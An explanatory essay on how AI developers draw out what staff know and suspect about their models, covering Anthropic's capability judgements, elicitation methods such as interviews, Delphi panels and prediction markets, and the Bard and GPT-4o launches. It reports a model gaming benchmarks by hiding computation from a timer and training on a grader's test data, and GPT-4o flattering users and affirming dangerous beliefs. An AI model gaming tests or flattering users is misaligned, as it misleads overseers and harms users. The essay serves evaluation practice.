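# How AI developers find out what their own staff know and suspect about their models

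## What staff know, what they suspect, and why a developer has to ask

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic judged that its new language model, Claude Mythos Preview, fell below the level of ability at which the company's safety policy treats AI research as automated. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model bases this judgement mainly on employees' experience rather than on test scores. Employees had used the model extensively in their daily work, and it did not seem close to replacing the company's research scientists and engineers, especially the more senior ones. Anthropic said the basis for this judgement was hard to make legible.

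People who build and use an AI model every day learn things about it that tests don't record. They find out which tasks it does badly and which of its claims need checking, and they form suspicions that they never get round to investigating. Staff elicitation is any deliberate way of getting employees to state what they know or suspect, such as hands-on trials, questionnaires, interviews, reporting channels and inquiries after an incident. It differs from capability elicitation, in which testers use prompts, tools or extra training to get a model to show the most it can do. Developers now rely partly on employees' answers when they tell the public how dangerous a model is, and outsiders have few ways of checking those answers.

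### Knowledge that resists a direct question

Practised people often cannot say what they know. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, gives the example of a cyclist who can truthfully say she knows how to ride a bicycle but cannot explain how she keeps her balance. She may even have a mistaken theory of it and still ride well. Polanyi's explanation is that she attends to the ride and only relies on the many small muscular movements that make it up, and people can report what they attend to far better than what they rely on. Her knowledge of the movements is tacit to the extent that she cannot say what they are. If she turned her whole attention to them, her riding would break down.

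Recognition works the same way. In Polanyi's day, the British police kept a file of 550 facial features from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but they used the likeness only as one clue among others. Polanyi also recalled that the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice and recognised the man only when he saw a film of him walking. Medical students learn symptoms from textbooks, but they learn to diagnose by seeing patients.

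An engineer who has worked with one model for months may be sure within hours that a new version has changed, yet be unable to say how. Perhaps it gives way sooner when she objects, or reports a job as finished after less checking. Because she has relied on such signs without attending to them, she may have no answer to a questionnaire item about the model's carefulness. She would have more to say if a colleague asked her questions while she used the model for an hour. Anthropic made a similar point about Mythos Preview, writing that regular users of several models know each to have its own character, and that formal evaluations often miss the subtler aspects. For the first time, it also included a section called "Impressions", a collection of outputs that staff had found striking or revealing.

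Polanyi thought such knowledge could be partly described. Motion studies, for example, can identify some of the movements in a skill, though never all of them. He also cited an experiment by two psychologists, Lazarus and McCleary, that should worry anyone who designs a staff questionnaire. They flashed nonsense syllables at their subjects and followed certain ones with an electric shock. The subjects soon anticipated the shock at the right syllables, but when questioned they named the wrong ones. Similarly, an engineer could be right that a model has changed but wrong about how, and a developer that dismissed her report because her explanation failed would lose a correct observation.

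A developer needs a somewhat wider definition of tacit knowledge than Polanyi's for it to be useful. Here it means whatever a person knows from practice but has not put, or cannot easily put, into words, including things she could readily state if given the chance.

### Three situations

When the people making decisions about a model lack some fact about it, either someone on the staff knows it and has not said so, someone suspects it and has not checked, or nobody knows.

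An employee who knows something about a model may not tell the people who need to know. She may not know how to describe it, may assume that everyone has noticed, or may fear the consequences of speaking. A good question can draw the fact out if the developer asks the right person and makes it safe to answer. Sometimes employees have already reported what they know, but not to the people assessing the model. Anthropic, for example, went through its internal reports of problems with Mythos Preview and picked out representative cases to illustrate the model's shortcomings.

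Asking staff what they suspect reveals beliefs they have not verified, which somebody then has to test. In the first weeks of Mythos Preview's internal use, several people claimed that the model had independently made a major contribution to research. Anyone surveying staff then would have counted those claims as findings. When Anthropic followed up each claim, it found a real contribution that was smaller than it had first appeared, or of a different kind. For some of the apparent discoveries, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a human had specified.

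Knowing and suspecting can be hard to tell apart, as the example of the imaginary engineer shows. She knows that the new version feels different to her, but she only suspects that the model itself has changed, because her project, her prompts or the surrounding software may have changed in the same week. She may feel equally sure of both, so a developer has reason to ask staff what they have seen as well as what they think.

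If no employee knows the answer, a questionnaire can collect only guesses and admissions of ignorance, and surveying more people does not make the guesses better informed. During the same evaluations, Anthropic found a bug in its own test software, which had been limiting models to a working memory of 200,000 tokens (the chunks of text a model reads) even when they could handle a million. Presumably no employee could have reported the bug before someone found it. Other questions are about things that have not happened yet. In April, Anthropic could not observe how much Mythos Preview would contribute to building its successors, because those successors had not been built.

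Anthropic has since conceded that it can be ignorant in this way about its own progress. The commentator thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes a November 2026 update to the company's S-1, the document a company files with the American securities regulator before selling shares to the public. In it, Anthropic said that it had in the past failed to identify a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards, and that this might happen again. Asking staff can at least reveal that no one has looked into a matter, but the developer then has to run an experiment, take a measurement or wait to learn the missing fact.

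### Why the builders have no blueprint

Makers of ordinary software are mostly not in this position. Programmers write the rules the program follows, and when it misbehaves, someone can usually find the line of code responsible.

Developers shape a language model's behaviour indirectly. They write a training procedure and choose the data, and the procedure adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs fit the training objective. The finished numbers aren't labelled with the behaviours they produce. Anthropic trained Mythos Preview on text from the public internet, other public and private datasets, and material generated by other models. It then trained the model further to try to match its behaviour to the constitution, a published document that describes how the company wants its models to act. Anthropic had to find out afterwards whether this training had worked.

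Abilities can therefore appear that no one set out to create. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model released in July, reports that the company did not deliberately train it on cybersecurity tasks. But in a benchmark built on flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, it produced 99 complete exploits, compared with 2 for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Anthropic says the likely cause is general improvement. Faults are no easier to trace. Mythos Preview gave wrong information in reply to direct questions and made choices that would look strange in a human researcher. Anthropic had known about these problems in its models generally for months, and several full-time employees were working on them, but there was no faulty rule they could find and delete.

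A model's developers study it much as outsiders do, by giving it tasks and examining what it does. Before opening Mythos Preview to its own staff on 24 February, Anthropic held a 24-hour review, its first of this kind, to gain some assurance that the model would not damage internal systems. Developers do have better access than anyone else. They can test versions from the middle of training or without safeguards, read transcripts of the training itself, and inspect the numerical activity inside the model as it works, though experiments are needed to show how much this access helps. Their staff also use the model all day, often before any outsider has tried it.

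### Cards, policies and thresholds

A system card is a document a developer publishes with a model to report how it tested the model and what risks it thinks the model poses. Anthropic published a card of more than 240 pages for Mythos Preview, even though it withheld the model from general release because of its hacking ability. Anthropic also issues risk reports that cover all its models at once, and each new system card explains how far the new model changes the assessment in the latest report.

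Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary safety policy that sets out how the company intends to handle the most serious dangers from its models. Under the third version, which dates from February 2026, specialists write up their findings about a model, colleagues comment, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision.

Capability thresholds are the levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards or further analysis under such a policy. Anthropic has thresholds for help with chemical and biological weapons, for example, and one for AI research that a model can cross in two ways. The first is being able to substitute for all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which the company takes to mean within a factor of five. The second is dramatically accelerating AI progress through automation, so that roughly two years' worth happens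 in one. Anthropic worries about a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of AI, and wants the threshold to trigger early in such a loop. No single test measures either ability directly, since a company can't practically replace its whole research staff with a model as an experiment.

### How the tests ran out

Developers used to address this question with rule-out tests, which check whether a model lacks a skill it would need to automate research. A model that fails such a test cannot automate research, provided that the testers gave it a fair chance. A bug that cuts the model's working memory, for example, could make it fail a test it would otherwise pass. Passing does not show that a model can automate research, because the skill may be a small part of what research requires.

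Anthropic's suite for AI research consisted of short engineering and research tasks, with thresholds expressed as hours of equivalent human effort. Anthropic published the scores below for Mythos Preview in April and for Opus 5 in July.

| Task | Threshold | Mythos Preview | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a low-level program ("kernel") | 300× = 40 hours | 399.42× | 449.46× |
| Forecasting a time series (error; lower is better) | below 5.3 = 40 hours | 4.55 | 5.68 |
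| Speeding up language-model training | above 4× = 4–8 hours | 51.91× | 68.54× |
| Training a controller for a four-legged robot | above 12 = 4 hours | 30.87 | 31.3 |
| Writing a compiler (share of complex tests passed) | 90% = 40 hours | 77.2% | 80.91% |

Anthropic wrote in the text of the April card that Mythos Preview exceeded the top human thresholds on all the tasks, but the caption to the results lists one exception, and the compiler score is consistent with the caption. For Opus 5 it counted two exceptions. In both cases it concluded that the suite no longer provided evidence that a model falls short. Strictly speaking, failing a rule-out test still rules something out, but Anthropic does not rely on the remaining failures, and it is probably right not to. Opus 5 narrowly missed the forecasting threshold that Mythos Preview had cleared three months earlier, though Anthropic places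 Opus 5 at the frontier of its models in AI research. That miss looks more like variation between models or runs than a missing prerequisite.

Developers also have to interpret high scores. On the training task, Mythos Preview moved the relevant computation into a function that the timer did not measure, and on the forecasting task it found the grader's test data and trained on it. Anthropic had not seen either trick in these evaluations before. It excluded the affected runs, and people checked every top-scoring attempt by hand.

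The tests ran out before they settled the question partly because current models excel at the tasks that make good tests, which are well defined and have answers someone can verify. The remaining work is open-ended, and its failures take hours to appear. In Anthropic's biology testing, for example, Opus 5 roughly matched another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, on automated tests. The company then asked each model to run a 24-hour protein-design project on a budget of $10,000 and deliver 30 designs. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. One run of Opus 5 produced 17 unranked designs after abandoning part of the goal, and the other delivered nothing and was silent for its last eight hours. Three runs are thin evidence, and the Opus 5 runs used an early version of the model, but they showed a difference that the automated scores had not.

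Once models have saturated the tests, developers have to rely more on judgement. Anthropic acknowledged in April that it was left with two weaker kinds of evidence, which were acceleration in noisy, backward-looking trends and reports from internal users, which it called inherently subjective and not necessarily reliable. The shift had begun earlier, with the previous flagship model, Claude Opus 4.6. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that most of the autonomy tests were saturated and that Anthropic had based its determination primarily on a survey of 16 employees. Daily use was still the most significant factor in the verdict on Opus 5 in July. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, again describes the model as far from substituting for research staff.

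Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026), and the model's system card still placed it below the AI research threshold. A day later, by thezvi's account, the updated S-1 stated that the company had met the threshold. The policy applies where Anthropic either observes or expects the specified acceleration, and the company based its determination on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on direct observation of a model. Thezvi thinks the current model had already met the threshold, and complains that Anthropic decides marginal cases on "vibes", with staff gathering a great deal of data and then deciding by feel. He grants that most of the resulting decisions have been good, but objects that Anthropic has not said which results on its biological and cyber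 tests would have changed its mind, so an outsider cannot tell a sound judgement from a convenient one.

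## Methods for drawing out unstated and uncertain knowledge

### The Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas had escaped through it. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had advised NASA to wait for warmer weather. No shuttle had flown with its seals colder than 53°F (12°C), and forecasters expected an air temperature of about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time.

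One of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, had inspected seals from earlier flights. He told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that after the coldest launch he had found grease as black as coal between the rings, along a wide arc of the joint. After a launch at 75°F he had seen less of it, and it was not as black. He concluded that cold made the seals slower to close. On the conference call that evening, someone asked him to quantify his concern. He answered that he had no data to quantify it, and knew only that the cold was "away from goodness" in the company's experience. Someone else pointed out that the seals had leaked on the warm flight too. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says* reported that NASA officials later explained they had rejected the advice because the data "didn't hold together".

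Their objection had some merit, since a leak at 75°F shows that cold was not the only cause. But Boisjoly was arguing about how bad the leaks were, which he had judged by looking at hardware that most people on the call had never handled. He showed Thiokol's managers his photographs again during a private break in the call, and stopped when he saw that nobody was listening.

By then the burden of proof had shifted. A senior NASA engineer had said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. During the break, a Thiokol executive told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the managers reversed the recommendation. Lund testified that his company had always had to show that it was ready to fly, but that evening it had tried and failed to prove that the motor would not work.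 Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that a proof that all the seals would fail would have been wrong, because five of them held.

An unproven suspicion can justify a delay if decision-makers weigh how likely and how bad a failure would be against the harm of waiting. Suppose losing a shuttle is a thousand times as bad as waiting for a warmer day. Waiting is then worthwhile if the cold adds more than 1 in 1,000 to the chance of losing the shuttle, even without proof that the seals would fail.

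The suspicion also weakened as people passed it on. After an earlier call that day, one NASA manager thought Thiokol was recommending a delay. Another, Stanley Reinartz, thought it was only raising questions and decided not to tell the next level of management. The officials who gave final approval never learned that the engineers had objected.

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, Feynman found similar gaps between estimates of the risk. Working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight. Management put it at 1 in 100,000, which would mean one expected loss in 300 years of daily flights. The engineers also disagreed with each other about the chance of main engine failure. Those at NASA's Marshall centre estimated 1 in 300, those at the manufacturer 1 in 10,000, and an independent consultant 1 or 2 in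 100. NASA management again claimed 1 in 100,000. A developer that collects estimates from its staff therefore needs to record who gave each one and what it was based on.

### Interviews about a real incident

Boisjoly's colleagues asked him for a number when his best evidence was a comparison between two greasy joints. The critical decision method, which starts from this kind of evidence, is a long interview about one difficult incident from the expert's own work. The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed it in the 1980s while studying how fire commanders make decisions.

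The expert first tells the story without interruption. The interviewer repeats it back, and together they build a timeline and mark the points where the expert's understanding changed or she could have acted differently. At each of these points, the interviewer asks what the expert saw or heard, what she expected to happen next, and what else she considered doing. Finally, the interviewer asks hypothetical questions, such as whether a novice would have noticed the same things and what the expert would have done if one sign had been missing.

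Asking people to go through particular cases they remember brings out knowledge they use without noticing, because they recall details that a general question misses. Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter used this method in 1993 with nurses who cared for premature babies. The nurses could often tell that a baby was developing an infection before laboratory tests confirmed it, but at first they attributed this to intuition or experience. When they went through particular cases, they described specific signs, some of which were not in the medical literature of the time.

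An interviewer could ask an engineer who distrusts a new model to recount, step by step, the last job it did badly for her. She might recall that it began summarising error messages instead of quoting them, and that she started checking its work from then on. She might also be wrong, since people rebuild memories as they tell them and can misidentify the cues they respond to, like the subjects in the electric-shock experiment that Polanyi described. Her account is therefore a hypothesis, which the developer can test against logs of the model's sessions if it keeps them. The bigger drawback is that each interview takes a skilled interviewer an hour or more and covers only one incident.

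### Can a company write its tacit knowledge down?

In *The Knowledge-Creating Company* (1995), Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi argued that an organisation's knowledge grows as people convert it between tacit and explicit forms. People first share tacit knowledge by working together, then put it into words, diagrams or metaphors. They then combine the results with other documents and absorb these through practice until the knowledge is tacit again.

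Nonaka and Takeuchi's best-known case is a bread-making machine from the Japanese company Matsushita. Early prototypes kneaded the dough badly, so Ikuko Tanaka, a software developer on the project, trained with the head baker of an Osaka hotel. She noticed that he twisted the dough as he stretched it. She described the motion to the engineers as a "twisting stretch", and they changed the machine to imitate it.

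Critics doubt that anyone converted the baker's skill. Haridimos Tsoukas argued that Nonaka and Takeuchi had misread Polanyi by treating tacit knowledge as a stock of statements not yet written down. Stephen Gourlay found the evidence for the four conversions anecdotal and open to other explanations. Rodrigo Ribeiro and Harry Collins studied the bread machine and concluded that it did not contain the baker's knowledge. The machine reproduced one movement, and its designers and users supplied the rest.

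I find the critics persuasive about the theory, though Tanaka's apprenticeship still worked as a way of finding things out.

 A developer could copy it by having someone from its evaluation team work beside a heavy user of the model for a week.

### The premortem

Some suspicions stay unspoken because voicing them seems disloyal. Klein's premortem, described in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2007, asks everyone on a team for their doubts. Before the team commits to a plan, its leader asks everyone to imagine that the plan has failed badly and to spend a few minutes writing down reasons why. They take turns reading out one reason each until the lists are exhausted, and the team then revises the plan. For a new model, the leader might say that the company has had to withdraw it six months after release. Unlike Thiokol's engineers before the Challenger launch, staff don't have to prove that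 the failure will happen.

Advocates of the premortem usually cite a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington. Participants explained events that the researchers presented as past or future, and as certain or uncertain. They gave more reasons when they took the outcome as certain, whereas placing it in the past made little difference by itself. The researchers did not test whether the extra reasons were correct, so the experiment does not support the claim, which advocates often make, that people became better at identifying the causes of future outcomes.

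In a later experiment, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins had students assess a plan for handling a flu epidemic. A premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than listing pros and cons did. That can help an overconfident team, but a developer can't tell whether a plan is good from a method that lowers confidence in good and bad plans alike. A premortem is best used as an easy way to collect suspicions for testing.

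### Delphi panels

Rank shaped the Challenger decision, since everyone knew which opinion was the vice president's. The Delphi method, developed at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, hides who holds each opinion. Experts receive the same briefing, and each writes down an estimate with reasons. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of the estimates and arguments, and the experts revise their answers, usually over two or three rounds. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) gives three to four months as the typical length of a three-round study.

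Expert elicitation suits questions for which people have some evidence but no measurement. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends using it for AI dangers that have no historical record, and treating the estimates as degrees of belief that can be updated with new test results.

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried a variant called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), in which participants talk between rounds to share evidence and clear up ambiguous wording, but need not agree. The experts estimated how likely a criminal group was to succeed in creating malware with a language model's help, given the hardest hacking exercise the model could solve. They started from a 25% chance of success for a group without a model. For each of five exercises,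 they had seven and a half minutes to make an estimate, five to discuss it and two and a half to revise it.

The experts put the chance at 30–35% with the models of early 2025, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest exercises. Their opinions differed widely, partly for reasons unrelated to AI. The researchers discarded two experts' answers after learning that the two had misread the question.

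A longer study followed in December. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, approached 43 cybersecurity experts, of whom nine took part. For each item, the experts gave a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lay between the two extremes. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, explains that this sequence is meant to reduce overconfidence. Each expert had to give about 50 such sets of answers for a single attack scenario, and the whole process took weeks or months. Even so, one expert seems to have overlooked the starting value and gave an estimate three times lower.

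The researchers also checked whether experts whose answers were far from the group's gave wider ranges. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38, so some outliers were about as confident as everyone else. Murray and colleagues suggest that such people may be overconfident, but they note that their measure assumes equal access to information, which employees of an AI developer don't have. Someone who has seen a model delete its own logs should be confident in an answer far from the group's, and a facilitator who nudges her towards the middle loses especially valuable information.

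Several researchers have replaced the human experts with language models to save time. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) does this for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Its panel consisted of 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini in 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst. The copies answered for up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of their estimates fell below 10 percentage points. On 100 forecasting questions with known outcomes, the panel was better calibrated than the human forecasts used for comparison, meaning its stated probabilities came closer to how often the events happened.

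Barrett and colleagues also calculated how sure a developer would have to be of each step in such an argument. For a fragment with seven independent parts, all of which had to hold, 95% confidence in the conclusion required 99.3% confidence in every part (0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95). One claim in their example was that the developer would take a dangerous system offline within a day. An employee who has watched executives handle earlier incidents may have good evidence about that, whereas fifty copies of a model can draw only on their training data and the researchers' prompt.

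Lorenz and Fritz had panels of language models predict how well AI agents would score on three cybersecurity benchmarks. For the two most advanced models, the correlation between predicted and true scores was between 0.91 and 0.98. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the predictions no longer tracked the true scores. The panels evidently relied on public information about the agents, which would not help them identify a flaw that only a few employees have noticed.

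Such panels may be more useful for testing questions before a developer puts them to staff. When the models' answers about a ransomware scenario differed consistently from those of human experts, Lorenz and Fritz traced the difference to an ambiguity in the question. After they reworded it, the panels gave consistent estimates. None of these studies involved a developer asking its own staff about its own model.

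### Weighting experts by their record

A Delphi facilitator usually gives every expert the same weight. In *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), the mathematician Roger Cooke proposed weighting experts by their performance. In his method, analysts mix the questions they care about with "seed" questions, whose answers the analysts know but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high estimate, with only a 5% chance, in her view, that the truth is below the low one and only a 5% chance that it is above the high one.

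If an expert is well calibrated, then on 20 seed questions about one true answer should fall below the lowest of her three values, nine between the lowest and the middle, nine between the middle and the highest, and one above the highest. Suppose the counts are instead six, four, four and six, which means her ranges are far too narrow. Cooke measures the mismatch as 2N Σ s ln(s/p), where N is the number of questions, s the observed share in each band and p the expected share. In this example the mismatch is about 30. A well-calibrated expert would do that badly by chance only slightly more than once in a million times. This probability is her calibration score. The analyst calculates her weight by multiplying it by a second score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cutoff get no weight.

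Robert Clemen objected that early tests of the method judged the weights on the same seed questions used to set them. Abigail Colson and Cooke later set the weights with some of the questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weighting still beat equal weighting in most of the studies they examined, but by a smaller margin.

A staff survey such as Anthropic's could easily include seed questions, for instance about how often the new model had passed a set of tests whose results the respondents had not seen. Choosing relevant ones is harder, because someone who predicts test scores well may have no special insight into whether a model would deceive its users, and nobody has a long list of settled questions about deception.

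### Betting inside the company

In a company prediction market, employees trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. If a contract that pays $1 trades at 30 cents, the traders collectively put the chance at about 30%. The market can gather scattered knowledge from people a survey designer might not think to ask, and traders don't have to explain their reasoning.

Google ran a large prediction market called Prophit, which co-founder Larry Page helped present to staff. About 20% of all employees placed bets over the following three years, according to Asterisk's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google*. Bo Cowgill, who worked on Prophit, and Eric Zitzewitz later analysed markets at Google, Ford and a third company they did not name. The markets' forecasts had a mean squared error up to a quarter lower than those of the companies' experts. Prices in Google's markets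 were too optimistic about the company, but the biases shrank as traders gained experience.

Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland (2021), in *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting*, noted that Google had started a new internal prediction market. The Deep View's *Prediction markets*, citing The Information, reports that Anthropic has also built one, which uses play money. Its example is a bet on when a team will finish a project.

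Unlike such questions, whether a model has a hidden flaw can't be settled just by waiting. The bet would have to be on something like whether the company's testers will confirm the flaw by June. Suppose the flaw has a 60% chance of being real, and the testers have a 30% chance of finding it in time if it is. The contract should then trade at about 18 cents, and a manager who took this for the chance of a flaw would greatly underestimate it. The price also wouldn't show her why people suspect a flaw, so she would not know where to look.

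Public betting markets can also give employees a financial incentive to reveal what they know against the developer's wishes. The Information reported that four accounts on the betting site Polymarket together made over $13,000 by predicting when OpenAI would release GPT-5.2, which added to suspicions of insider trading. OpenAI has since banned employees from betting on confidential information and fired one who did, according to Semafor's *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026).

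### Reporting near misses in confidence

The methods so far depend on someone deciding to ask. Aviation also has a standing system that lets people report what they know without being asked. In 1974 an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain. A crew from another airline had narrowly avoided the same accident a few weeks earlier. Their company had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the rest of the industry.

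The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976. Pilots, controllers and others send accounts of incidents to NASA, which runs the system but cannot punish anyone. Its analysts read each report, call the sender if they need more detail, remove identifying details and alert the industry to hazards. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can impose penalties, generally waives them for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. Crimes and accidents are excluded. Unlike legal channels for reporting wrongdoing, the system accepts reports of incidents in which nobody did anything wrong.

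Voluntary reporting with protection from penalties, as used in aviation, can bring out things that people know but would otherwise keep to themselves, including small events that look unimportant until the same report arrives from five airports. It cannot show how common a problem is, because people choose what to report and the protection affects their choices.

An organisation can also draw the wrong lesson from near misses. Before Challenger, gas had eroded a seal to a depth of one-third of its radius, and NASA officials said this left a safety factor of three, because a seal in a test had failed only when cut a full radius deep. Feynman objected that the seals were not supposed to erode at all, so the damage was a sign that nobody understood the joint. When a safeguard stops a model from doing something it should never have attempted, an AI developer can likewise count the episode as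 a success for the safeguard or ask why the model tried.

### Combining three estimates

Suppose three employees put the chance that a model has a particular flaw at 5%, 20% and 60%. The simplest summary is their average, 28%. Many forecasters prefer to take the geometric mean of the odds. The three probabilities correspond to odds of 1 to 19, 1 to 4 and 3 to 2, or 0.053, 0.25 and 1.5. The cube root of their product is 0.27, which converts back to a probability of 21%.

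The choice of averaging method matters more when the estimates are small and far apart. With the consultant's figure set at 1.5 in 100, the plain average of Feynman's four engine-failure estimates is about 1 in 220, because the highest estimate dominates it. The geometric mean of the odds is about 1 in 2,100, lower by a factor of nearly ten.

Neither calculation accounts for why the employees disagree. If the third person was thinking of a bug in an older version, the developer should discard her estimate, and the other two average 12.5%. If all three started from a shared view that such flaws occur in 10% of models, and each then saw independent evidence, the developer should combine the evidence instead of averaging the estimates. The starting odds are 1 to 9. The first person's evidence roughly halves them, the second's multiplies them by 2.25 and the third's by 13.5. Together they raise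 the probability to about 62%, which is higher than any of the three estimates and so higher than any average of them.

A developer can often find out which of these situations applies by asking the third person what she saw. If she has a transcript, a colleague can try to reproduce the behaviour the same day.

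## Staff who tried the model before launch: Google's Bard (2023) and GPT-4o (2025)

Before launching a model, developers usually let some of their own staff use it. This hands-on testing, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check", can reveal faults that nobody thought to write a test for. Google did this with tens of thousands of employees in 2023, and OpenAI did it with a group of specialists in 2025. Both companies heard doubts about their models but launched them anyway.

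### Bard

Google announced Bard, its rival to ChatGPT, on 6 February 2023. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, then asked employees to spend two to four hours each testing it, according to CMSWire. Google opened Bard to some members of the public on 21 March. By then about 80,000 employees had tried it, according to *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai said the Bard chatbot would make mistakes* (Prakash, 2023). Pichai warned staff that day that users would surprise them and that things would go wrong.

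Some employees had already decided Bard was not ready. In April, Bloomberg reported that staff had called it a "pathological liar", and that its advice on scuba diving and landing a plane could have caused serious injury or death. In February, one employee had written to colleagues that Bard was "worse than useless" and asked Google not to launch it. Almost 7,000 people saw the message and many agreed, according to Windows Central's *Google reportedly ignored warnings before launching the 'worse than useless' Bard*.

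That number doesn't show what staff as a whole thought, because people can read a message without agreeing with it, and those who disagree often don't reply. Other employees thought the safety checks were adequate and Bard was safer than its rivals, according to InsideHook's *Google Employees Called AI Chatbot Bard a "Pathological Liar"*, another summary of Bloomberg's report. Some complaints were also more useful than others. A reviewer can do little with "worse than useless", but can check a complaint about a scuba diving answer by repeating the question and showing the result to an instructor.

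Google also had formal reviewers, and in March two of them recommended blocking the release, according to a New York Times report cited by Business Insider (2023). Bloomberg reported that the company's AI governance lead overruled her team's risk assessment. The allegation that the lead also edited the reviewers' responses before they went to senior leaders comes from a single former employee, whom Fox Business' *How a 'code red' meeting and ChatGPT led execs to take 'shortcuts'* does not name.

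Google maintained that AI ethics remained a top priority, according to Futurism. After the launch, a spokesperson told Prakash that Bard was at an early stage and could sometimes give inaccurate or inappropriate information. But two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews were almost entirely voluntary outside sensitive areas such as biometrics. Digital Trends, citing Bloomberg, reports that ethics staff were told not to get in the way of generative AI tools. If these accounts are right, the reviewers could state their objection clearly but had no power to delay anything.

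### A model that flattered its users

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in early 2025. OpenAI released an update to it over 24 and 25 April. The new version was sycophantic, seeking users' approval at the expense of honesty. When someone mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it replied that the idea had potential. The example comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

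Other replies were more dangerous. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a user who said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT answered that it was proud of the user for speaking so clearly. An expert told Fortune (2025) that a model that behaves like this can reinforce mistaken beliefs about health or money.

By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT‑4o, which took about 24 hours. It explained what had happened in a short statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and then on 2 May in a much fuller post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

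OpenAI trains its updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

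For example, suppose the main signal scores a candid answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores them at 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the candid answer's total is 0.8 − 0.3w and the flattering answer's is 0.6 + 0.3w. The candid answer scores higher when w is below one-third. Above that, training pushes the model towards flattery, even though nobody chose that as a goal.

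Thumbs-up clicks may be a poor guide to quality. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) finds it obvious why a frustrated user would press thumbs down, but has long wondered who regularly presses thumbs up. He thinks GPT-4o probably learned to score well on a simple predictor of those clicks, because reinforcement learning increases whichever reward is easiest to increase.

### What each check found

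OpenAI had checked the update in four main ways before releasing it to everyone.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, on prepared datasets | Generally good, including on behaviour |
| Expert hands-on testing | How the model came across to experienced model designers | "Felt" slightly off to some; some worried about tone and style |
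| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health | Among the highest scores of the candidate versions |
| A/B tests | Ratings, preferences and usage patterns among a small number of users | Users preferred it and were more likely to return daily |

The safety result and the detail about daily returns come from Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI's engineers created many candidate versions and kept the handful that did best on intelligence and safety. In the A/B tests, which compare results from groups of users given different versions, a version that staff called HH stood out.

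OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although sycophancy was against its Model Spec, the document describing how its models should behave. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the launch process. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, and Georgetown Law points to test sets that anyone could download. OpenAI's safety evaluations were unlikely to detect sycophancy because they concentrated on people trying to cause harm, whereas HH could harm someone who only wanted advice.

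The A/B tests could not fill this gap either, because people may return to a chatbot for its good advice or for its praise, and the usage figures look the same. OpenAI also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as a reward during training, and then as evidence that the training had gone well.

### What the testers noticed

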